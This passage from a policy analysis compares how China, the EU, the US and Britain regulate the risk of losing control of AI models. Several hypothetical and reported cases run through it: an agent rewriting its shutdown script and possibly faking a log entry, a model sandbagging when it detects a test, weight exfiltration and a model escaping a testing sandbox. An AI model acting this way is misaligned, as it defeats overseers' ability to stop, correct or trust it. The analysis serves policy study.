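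The method has several weaknesses, some of which the Future of Life Institute admits. It relies mostly on public information and cannot verify what companies claim, so it has trouble distinguishing a company that does no safety work from one that does not publish it. The problem is worse for Chinese firms, which may report to regulators what an American firm would put on its website. Alibaba and DeepSeek also did not answer the survey. To reduce this bias, the institute gave reviewers a briefing on Chinese rules, which helps them understand why information is missing but does not supply it.

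Some indicators can also give companies credit for actions that do not make a model easier to stop. These include signing the EU's code of practice, reporting to a G7 process to which China does not belong, endorsing a statement against superintelligence, and answering the institute's own survey.

The reviewers chose their own weights, and not every reviewer graded every domain, so the 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba is meaningless. The Fs are more reliable, because using the same weights throughout would not raise the grade of a company that has published no tests. But the evidence predates Z.ai's staged release in August and DeepSeek's more recent work, so grades might be slightly higher in the next edition.

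### Copies that a developer cannot stop

The "one-click control" in TC260's 2025 framework requires someone who can operate it. When customers use a model through a company's servers, the company can do so. Once the company publishes the model's weights, the parameters that make it work, anyone can run a copy, and the developer can control only the copies it runs itself. Tse and colleagues write that a developer that publishes weights gives up the ability to restrict access, monitor use and roll back a release. Publication can't be undone, whereas a company that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later.

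Suppose Z.ai discovered, a month after publishing a model, that the model sometimes disabled its own shutdown script. The company could correct its own service at once, publish a repaired version and ask hosting sites to take down the faulty one. But organisations already running the old version would decide for themselves whether to switch, and versions that others had modified and renamed would stay in circulation. Z.ai would not know how many copies existed or who had them.

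Each operator could still stop their own copy, so control would pass to thousands of people, most of whom know much less about the model than its developer does. This is tolerable when a fault is obvious to the operator, but it fails if the operator doesn't notice the fault, doesn't care, or doesn't know the copy exists.

Running the largest open models takes a great deal of computing power and expertise, which Tse and colleagues give as a reason why malicious use of them is concentrated among well-resourced groups. By the same reasoning, a frontier model could run unnoticed in only a limited number of places, most of which probably belong to companies that a government could contact. This protection will weaken as smaller models catch up.

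Safety training does not reliably survive release either. Training a model on a few harmful examples can undo it, and ordinary fine-tuning, the extra training a business gives a model to suit its needs, can weaken it even when nobody intends harm. Together with the Shanghai laboratory's finding on contaminated data, this makes misalignment after release quite plausible. A hospital could fine-tune a well-behaved model on slightly bad data and end up with a dishonest one, even though the developer's test results were accurate for the model it released.

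Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the risks they analyse because they find "no substantial evidence that open-weight release exacerbates" it compared with closed release. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

Tse and colleagues may be right about how often models go wrong, since publishing a model's weights does not give it new aims. But the danger also depends on what anyone can do afterwards, and by their own account developers can do less once the weights are public. The lack of evidence is also less reassuring than it sounds, because companies learn of misconduct in closed models by monitoring them, and Tse and colleagues list monitoring among the first abilities a developer loses.

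Their document is more useful on loss of control than its stated scope suggests. It adopts the parent framework's red lines, including the one on loss of control, and recommends suspending the release of any model that crosses one. It also recommends that developers set lower thresholds for open models and disclose whether they monitor a model's whole chain of reasoning or only its final answers. The disclosure recommendation is aimed at models that plan something harmful while giving acceptable answers.

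Several technical remedies work better against misuse than against loss of control. Developers can filter weapons science out of the training data, which makes it hard to teach the model that material later. Loss of control has no such set of facts to remove, because an agent would evade its operators mainly by planning and writing code, and customers pay for those abilities. A hardware lock that let a model run only after an authorised party had decrypted it would do more to address loss of control. It would give the developer back some ability to stop the model, but nobody has shown that it works on a frontier model.

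Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners examined it first, then more users got access through the company's servers, and Z.ai published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Z.ai cited dual-use risks, meaning misuse, but a staged release would also give a company time to notice strange behavior in the model.

### The case for outside inspection

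Supporters of open release answer that it lets outsiders find dangers that a company would miss or hide. This is a serious argument, and it is stronger for loss of control than for most other risks. Independent researchers who have the weights can examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Some alignment research requires this, and it may be the only way to catch a model that performs well because it detects that it is being tested. Outsiders can also repeat a company's tests instead of relying on its reported results.

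Six of the eight Chinese models that the Shanghai laboratory tested in February 2026 had open weights, so the laboratory could test them without their developers' consent. Because Chinese developers publish little about their own testing, open weights are currently one of the main ways for outsiders to learn how these models behave.

Outside inspection of released models has limits. Tse and colleagues concede that it depends on enough people having the skill to inspect the models and the organisation to act on what they find. Most companies also keep their training data and code private, so an inspector might find that a model deceives but not which part of its training caused this. And because the inspection happens after release, it comes too late for the model to be withdrawn.

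A developer could get much of the benefit earlier by giving auditors full access to the weights before publishing them. Z.ai came close to this with GLM-5.3, although it brought in its partners because of dual-use risks. If the next group of partners also tested for deception and resistance to shutdown, it could report its findings before the company released the weights.

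## How Chinese and Western policies compare on loss of control

Z.ai let outsiders examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, although no Chinese rule clearly obliged it to. In the European Union, the developer of a very powerful model must by law assess it, and the EU's official guide to that duty lists loss of control among the risks a developer must always consider. The United States has no federal law of this kind, but California does. Britain relies on agreements with companies. Western policies differ enough that whether China or the West takes loss of control more seriously depends a good deal on which Western government is compared.

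### The European Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for the most advanced models. It specifies four "systemic" risks, meaning risks that could spread widely through the economy or society: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of the public or of powerful people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must always assess these four and look for others as well.

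The Code defines loss of control as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. The definition does not involve a malicious user, so the Code treats misalignment separately from its three other risks, which mostly concern misuse.

The European Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Article 55 of the Act legally requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code expected the chapter to concern only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement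 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

The duty has applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026, and models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For companies that signed the Code, the Commission will focus on whether they follow it. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it has to find another way to show officials that it complies.

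These duties also apply to a Chinese developer that puts a powerful enough model on the EU market, and the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk. On paper, a company in Beijing could therefore have more duties concerning loss of control under EU law than under the CAC's rules. It is unclear whether European officials would enforce them as strictly against a Chinese developer as against an American one.

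The Code also requires a developer to define measurable "tiers" as thresholds for each of the four risks, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. The developer chooses the tiers, so it could set them conveniently high, though it must justify its choice to the EU's AI Office.

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous autonomy, drafted a sample company policy to show what such tiers might look like. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) has two for loss of control:

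1. A model reaches the AI research tier if it can complete, half the time, machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of human researchers.
2. A model reaches the sabotage tier if it could undermine critical processes inside the company, for example by subverting the systems that monitor it or by smuggling out its own weights.

The research tier is defined by a number that a company can check. The sabotage tier is closer to what people fear but much harder to measure. METR acknowledges that its descriptions don't always explain how to measure a tier, and that the Code does not prescribe these particular tiers.

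The European Code's tiers share a weakness with TC260's five grades. Developers must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may also include what it tends to do. A fairly weak model that keeps resisting shutdown might therefore fall below every tier. The Code still gives developers a better chance of catching such a model, because it requires them to test for tendencies as well as abilities and include the results in their risk estimates.

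### Washington's voluntary accord

The US federal government came to the subject late and has relied on voluntary commitments. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, Newsday (2026) reported. Participation is voluntary for developers. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets the order, and a national security memorandum that followed a few days later, as a more cautious turn by an administration that had begun by scrapping its predecessor's AI rules. It is difficult to judge what the reviews cover, because on 9 September a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, was still asking the White House to publish the framework behind them.

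The accord of 29 September is public. Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and it commits the companies to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator does the same independently.
4. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

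The accord, as reprinted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits the companies to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", though it does not use the phrase "loss of control". Such conduct is misalignment in the sense used here because the developer did not intend it. The accord's controls apply during training, whereas China's binding rules on generative AI mostly begin when a service reaches the public.

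The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a common testing method, so each company can hire its own examiner and the companies will work out the standards among themselves.

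After a meeting with signers of the AI accord on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have board committees review compliance by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Journalists will be able to check whether the companies meet some of these deadlines, but will find it much harder to check whether an auditor looked for the right things.

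Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each set up an evaluation regime in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest on loss of control. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before even internal use, and would make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months.

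None of the three is law. Democrats won both houses in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party's plans for AI are still unclear. One of the bills would require government approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, companies may feel less free to refuse the June review than its voluntary label suggests, though refusing would apparently break no law.

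### American states and Britain

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses loss of control and puts obligations on developers, which no federal statute does. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, count it with the EU's Code among the recent instruments that do both. The law concerns catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

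Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess such risks, including the risk that a model they use only internally will get around their oversight. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The fuller duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for which a $1 million penalty is small.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 also covers frontier AI. The table below uses California's law to represent the states because it has been in force longest.

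Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit's declaration warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". China signed it ten months before TC260 published its first framework. At the Seoul summit the next year, companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

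The British government has not turned these promises into law. Its AI Security Institute tests models, usually by agreement with their developers, and has no power to stop a release. Reuters reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the sandbox in which the institute was testing it. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about it.

| Question | China | European Union | US federal government | US states (California) | United Kingdom |
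|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a policy name loss of control? | Yes, in guidance | Yes, in the Code | No; the accord names alignment and unintended access | Yes, in law | Yes, as "issues of control" in a declaration |
| Does it define the risk by the AI's own conduct? | Yes, in the 2026 entries on deception and refusal, though other senses remain | Partly: people can't direct or stop the model, and its conduct is a cause | Partly: hacking that nobody intended | Yes: evading control | Partly: misalignment with human intent |
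| Where does it rank? | Unranked, but the subject of one of five principles | One of four risks that developers must always assess | Unranked, beside cyber, biological and chemical threats | One of three routes to catastrophe | Beside misuse |
| Is there a measurable threshold? | No; five grades by use, intelligence and scale | Yes, but each developer sets its own | No | Yes for harm; developers set their own for capabilities | Only those that companies promised to set |
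| Who must test, mitigate or report? | Nobody, clearly, before release | Developers of the most powerful models | Nobody by law; six companies by promise | Large developers | Nobody by law |
| What is the sanction? | None | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction or recall | None | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

### A model that disables its own shutdown

Suppose a company is testing an agent in its own laboratory a few weeks before release, and both the company and the model are large enough for every law to apply. The agent is working on a long programming task. When the engineers send the command to stop it, it keeps working because it has already rewritten the script that carries out the command. The engineers then cut it off from the server. Nobody is hurt, and the agent has touched no outside system.

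In the **European Union**, a company that had signed the Code would have a good deal to do:

1. It would have to investigate. Loss of control is one of the four specified risks, so the company would need scenarios of how the behaviour might cause harm, up-to-date tests, including open-ended ones that look for surprises, and an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is.
2. It would compare the result with its tiers, leaving a safety margin in case the tests had understated what the model can do.
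3. If the risk was unacceptable, it would have to keep the model off the market or restrict it, add safeguards and assess the model again. This commitment covers continued development and the company's own use as well as sale.
4. If it went ahead, it would owe the AI Office a report by the time of release, justifying the decision. The report must include the test results and any transcript that materially helps to explain a risk. The record of an agent rewriting its shutdown script would be hard to leave out.

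The company would probably not have to report the episode straight away. The Code's reporting deadlines apply once a model has contributed to a serious incident. For example, companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious security breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights. An agent that only refused to stop is at most a "near miss", which the company must consider in its own reviews but has no deadline to report. If the company quietly scrapped the model, the AI Office might never see the transcript.

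**California** requires a developer to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days if a model uses deception to subvert its controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that openly overwrote the script would probably fall outside this rule, but it might well be covered if it also faked a log entry to show that it had stopped. The rule exempts behaviour in tests designed to provoke it, which seems sensible because companies would otherwise have a reason not to run them. Whether or not it had to report the incident, the company would have to follow its own published framework and could be fined for ignoring it.

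Under the **US federal** accord, one of the six companies should detect the behaviour, report it to the internal team, let the outside auditor examine the controls and have the board committee make sure the problem is fixed. The first layer specifically covers hacking and unauthorised access but not shutdown, so the agent falls under the general promise that the companies' technology will behave "as intended". The company could still release the model on schedule. A company that had not signed the accord would have no duty under it.

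**Britain** would also leave the decision to the company. A company that had joined the Seoul pledge ought to check the behaviour against its own thresholds, and might choose to share the finding with the AI Security Institute.

In **China**, the 2026 framework describes the developer's case almost exactly, in a box about models that disable their own shutdown, but the developer would have no clear legal duty to act. The rules on generative AI don't cover unreleased models, and the assessment before release concentrates on content, so the model could pass without the company mentioning the shutdown script. The Chinese government has probably described this event more fully than any other in the table, but its law would require as little of the developer as Britain's.

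### The case that China gives misalignment more standing

The argument for China's policies starts with the authority of those behind them. The country's most powerful internet regulator guides a national framework that has covered AI escaping human control since September 2024, ten months before the EU published its Code. Xi has also asked for measures against loss of control. All three versions of the framework address the subject, each more specifically than the last, while the US government reversed its AI policy in January 2025 and again, to a lesser degree, in June 2026. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents.

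The top two rows of the table support this when China is compared with the US federal government and Britain. The federal accord doesn't name loss of control, and the British wording is a phrase in a declaration that China also signed. An official in Beijing who wants to raise the problem of a model deceiving its testers can cite a national document about it, which helps in any bureaucracy.

The lower rows don't support the claim that China is ahead. China's framework has no threshold, duty or sanction for loss of control. The American accord is no more enforceable, but six company leaders signed it, and it includes some dates by which they should have acted. No company has made a similar promise to follow TC260's framework. The claim fails on nearly every row against the EU, since the Code also defines misalignment as a source of risk and sets out work to address it. China is ahead of two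 of its peers in its written policy, and the mandatory standard could put it ahead in law as well, but not before 2027.

### The case that China gives it less

A sceptic would judge governments by what they require of companies, not by what they write. The Chinese state can act quickly on problems it cares about. It made labels on AI content compulsory within a year of the first framework, and it has taken action against thousands of AI products over content and misuse. It has had more than two years to require tests for self-replication or resistance to shutdown, but has not required any. On this view, the omission is a choice, and the framework's warnings are weak evidence that the government takes these risks seriously.

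This is the better reading of the bottom half of the table as long as China is being compared with the EU or California. It is wrong as a claim about China and the West in general, because the US federal government and Britain have the same blanks. It is currently fairly normal for a country to have no binding rule on loss of control for its developers, and the EU is the exception.

Europe may also find it easier to be strict. Most of the companies that its rules bind are American, so the EU loses little if a rule delays a release. Strict rules in China would slow down its own leading companies in a race that its leaders want to win. California does regulate its home industry, and its law is milder than the EU's. It requires companies to publish a framework and follow it, but doesn't give the state the power to hold back a model. The Commission has also had its power to impose sanctions for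 only four months. It has not yet fined anyone over loss of control, and an actual fine would be stronger evidence that the EU is serious.

### The case that China means something else by control

The remaining possibility is that the two sides are measuring different things. The Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia found that Chinese policymakers generally treat AI as powerful but governable, with risks that technical standards, regulation and state oversight can contain. Americans more often debate whether anyone could contain it. China relies on duties for developers, official standards, security assessments and outside testing, and has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic has advocated.

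In its strongest form, the argument is that control in Chinese policy means the state's control over a whole field of technology. This control extends to weapons knowledge, foreign chips, public opinion and stray agents, which is why *shikong* and *kekong* cover so much. The EU's definition concerns whether people can still stop a particular model. On this argument, a Chinese official could treat a model that disables its shutdown script as one more fault for the supervision system to handle, and see no reason for a special regime.

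By 2026, the second row of the table doesn't show a wide gap between Chinese and Western concepts of loss of control. The EU's Code lists "a model's detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing" as an example of deception, and TC260's box describes the same behaviour. An engineer who knew one document could follow the other without much difficulty. Western policies also share China's confidence that AI can be governed. The Code assumes that safeguards can usually bring a risk down to an acceptable level, and the White House accord assumes that companies can do this with internal controls and an auditor.

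The remaining difference is who exercises control. In the EU, the developer makes the first judgement and officials check it. Under the American accord, the developer makes the judgement and hires someone to check it. Under China's policy on agents, officials decide which uses to allow in sensitive sectors and leave ordinary uses to companies and platforms. A government that takes this approach will naturally regulate services and sectors, which it can see and license, before it regulates behaviour in laboratories. This explains the focus of the Chinese rules better than indifference does. It doesn't excuse the gap in laboratory oversight, since a government with the CAC's reach could inspect laboratories if it wanted to.

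This is close to the view of Brian Tse of Concordia AI that Chinese and American experts agree on the risks but differ over framing and priority. The table fits his account, but governments within the West differ just as much. California's legislature and the White House are looking at the same companies, yet only California has made a model's evasion of control a matter of law. Tse was also talking about experts, whose agreement can put a risk into a framework, as it seems to have done in China. The last two rows of the table depend on what officials are willing to impose on industry.

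### Sharing a list with misuse

Chinese documents have always listed misuse and misalignment together, and the framework's fifth principle joins them in one phrase. Although misuse is easier to picture and test for, the framework's coverage of misalignment has grown from a single sentence in 2024 to several entries and two boxes. Listing the two together may even have helped. An official worried about fraud or data leaks can fund tools to detect and block agents without believing in runaway AI, and those tools would also catch some misaligned agents.

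China's record on loss of control is worse when lists of risks become tests. TC260's requirements of February 2024 included self-replication and deceptiveness, but the national standard that followed dropped them. The remaining risks are mostly about content, so concerns about content crowded them out more than concerns about misuse did.

The American accord also obscures misalignment, but in a different way. Participating companies promise to monitor alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", which are the usual categories of misuse. The promise would clearly cover a model that broke into a computer, but a model that deliberately failed a safety test without accessing anything it shouldn't would be easy to overlook.

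Three of the four risks specified in the EU's Code also lean towards misuse, but developers must define measurable tiers for all four, including loss of control. The Code allows other criteria only for risks that developers identify themselves. A developer therefore can't make up for having no loss-of-control tier with good results on weapons. METR's sample policy, for example, has two tiers for loss of control and one each for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons.

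China's agent standard could include this without adopting anything else from the EU. The announced plan names four problems, including deviation from intent. If each has its own test, an agent whose permissions are in order could still fail for ignoring a stop command. If laboratories give one overall mark, the permissions check will probably decide it, because they already know how to do that check.
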